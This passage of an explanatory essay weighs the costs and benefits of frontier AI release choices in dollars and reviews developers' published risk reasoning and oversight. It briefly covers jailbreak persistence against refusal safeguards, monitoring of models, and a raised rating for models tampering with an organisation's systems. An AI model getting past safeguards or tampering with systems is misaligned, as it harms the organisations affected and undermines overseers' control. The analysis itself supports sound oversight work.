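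A total in dollars doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose $10 billion of the $30 billion benefit from open weights goes to small firms and independent researchers who would get nothing from a restricted release. An analyst who thinks a dollar matters more to them might count that $10 billion twice. With middle damage, delay would then score $15 billion and restricted release $12 billion. But Surnow expects small firms to suffer some of the heaviest losses too. If they bear half of the damage and the analyst also counts those losses twice, restricted release scores higher again, at $11 billion compared with $9 billion for delay.

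### When another month of testing is worth it

More testing helps this decision only if the result could change it. Suppose the developer gives the low estimate a 30% chance of being right, the middle one 50% and the high one 20%. Without more evidence, restricted release has the highest expected value, $11.5 billion.

A perfect test would change the developer's choice only if it showed that damage would be low. The developer would then switch to delay with defender access and gain $4.75 billion. There is a 30% chance of that, so the test is worth about $1.4 billion (30% × $4.75 billion). That is more than the cost of waiting, even if the developer has to withhold the model from everyone for the month and gives up a twelfth of $11.5 billion, or about $1 billion.

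Real tests make mistakes. One that recognised low damage only half the time would be worth about $0.7 billion, less than the month costs. Mistaking high damage for low is worse, because it leads to choosing delay, which costs $24.5 billion more than restricted release when damage is high. A 5% chance of making that mistake whenever damage was high would reduce the test's value by another $0.2 billion.

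The calculation also shows that the developer should test whether damage would be below $32 billion, for example by estimating how many criminals could make money from more break-ins. Finding out whether damage would be $130 billion or $200 billion wouldn't change this decision, since restricted release is best either way. The developer can often collect the evidence it needs during a restricted release, while vetted users benefit, and can still publish the weights later.

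A delay can also reduce the damage itself if the developer uses the time to improve protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next frontier model six weeks to work on new protections, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In the example, expected damage from open weights is about $50 billion, and 5% of that would still occur under restricted release. If a month of work cut that share to 3%, it would prevent $1 billion of damage, about as much as the month of delay costs.

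### What developers published in 2026

Developers' published reasons for their 2026 release decisions were mainly capability tests and safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking skills. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), includes a dollar estimate of the harm.

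OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control. But it makes release decisions using levels defined by a model's abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it doesn't define that level with a number.

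Anthropic also expresses its conclusions in words. Section headings in its *Risk Report* (2026) describe various kinds of harm as "low", "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. These labels don't show how much the risk increased.

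To estimate damage, developers would have to interpret their test results. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths. But attackers can try again, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have succeeded at least once 99.5% of the time with the older model and 59% of the time with Astra. OpenAI's monitoring might stop such a person before the tenth attempt. The amount of damage the better refusals prevent depends on how persistent attackers are, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

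Companies know what some precautions cost. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If the computing costs $1 billion, monitoring adds $200 million. It would be worth that much if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, but people can debate whether it is plausible.

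### Objections, and who checks the numbers

Dollar estimates look more precise than they are, and people repeat the number without the range, as they did for years with the $10 billion estimate for NotPetya. Switching to verbal ratings doesn't solve this, because they are just as uncertain and the uncertainty is harder to see. It would help if developers published the level of estimated damage at which their decision would change. An outsider can dispute a statement like "We chose restricted release because we think damage would exceed $32 billion" without agreeing on an exact figure.

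A more serious worry is that developers will choose numbers to fit a decision they have already made. In the example, the middle damage estimate of $40 billion favours restricted release. A developer that wanted to publish could assume that a rival would catch up in half the time. If attacks are steady, damage falls to $20 billion, and delay followed by publication looks better, by $16 billion to $13 billion. But to be consistent, the developer must also halve the benefits, which makes restricted release better again, by $6 billion to $5 billion. A company that sells restricted access has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the danger of open weights. Developers could make such choices harder to hide by fixing the method and the rival's expected date before they see the test results, and by publishing the inputs.

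Even honest developers are judging their own products. OpenAI's leadership makes the final release decision and can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

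If Anthropic justifies a decision to go ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add given what rivals would do anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This check is sensible because such arguments can make almost any release look harmless. But the company can also rewrite its rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the policy's basic principle is flexibility and that adopting it broke promises people had relied on.

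The hardest objection to answer is that the people harmed by a release are often not the people who benefit. With low damage, publishing the weights immediately produces $30 billion in gains and $13 billion in losses, for a net benefit of $17 billion. A developer that expects to earn $3 billion from the release and risks a $1 million fine has little financial reason to care about other people's losses. Counting those losses reveals the problem but doesn't compensate anyone. A limit on large losses would protect outsiders from the worst outcomes, but they would still bear the ordinary losses.

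Outside review could address some of these problems. New York will require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a model, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't have to estimate damage in dollars, and they can remove trade secrets and security details. Lawmakers dropped mandatory outside audits from the New York and California laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although California's AI working group had recommended them. An earlier draft of the California law, SB 53, would have delayed a related requirement until 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

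A reviewer with confidential access could check inputs that a developer can't safely publish, such as how many serious, unfixed flaws the model has found or how often customers already try to misuse it. The reviewer could then rerun the estimate with a different date for the rival's model and see whether the preferred option changes. The US Treasury has insurers price terrorist attacks, and similar exercises could supply loss figures that don't come from the developer. Reviewers still couldn't determine the true probability of a rare disaster, because they have no more past cases to learn from than developers do.

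Reviewers also need some independence from the company that hires them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI supports independent assessments and government testing before release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before developers continue frontier training. A safety case of this kind would be a natural place to publish a damage estimate, along with the assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong.
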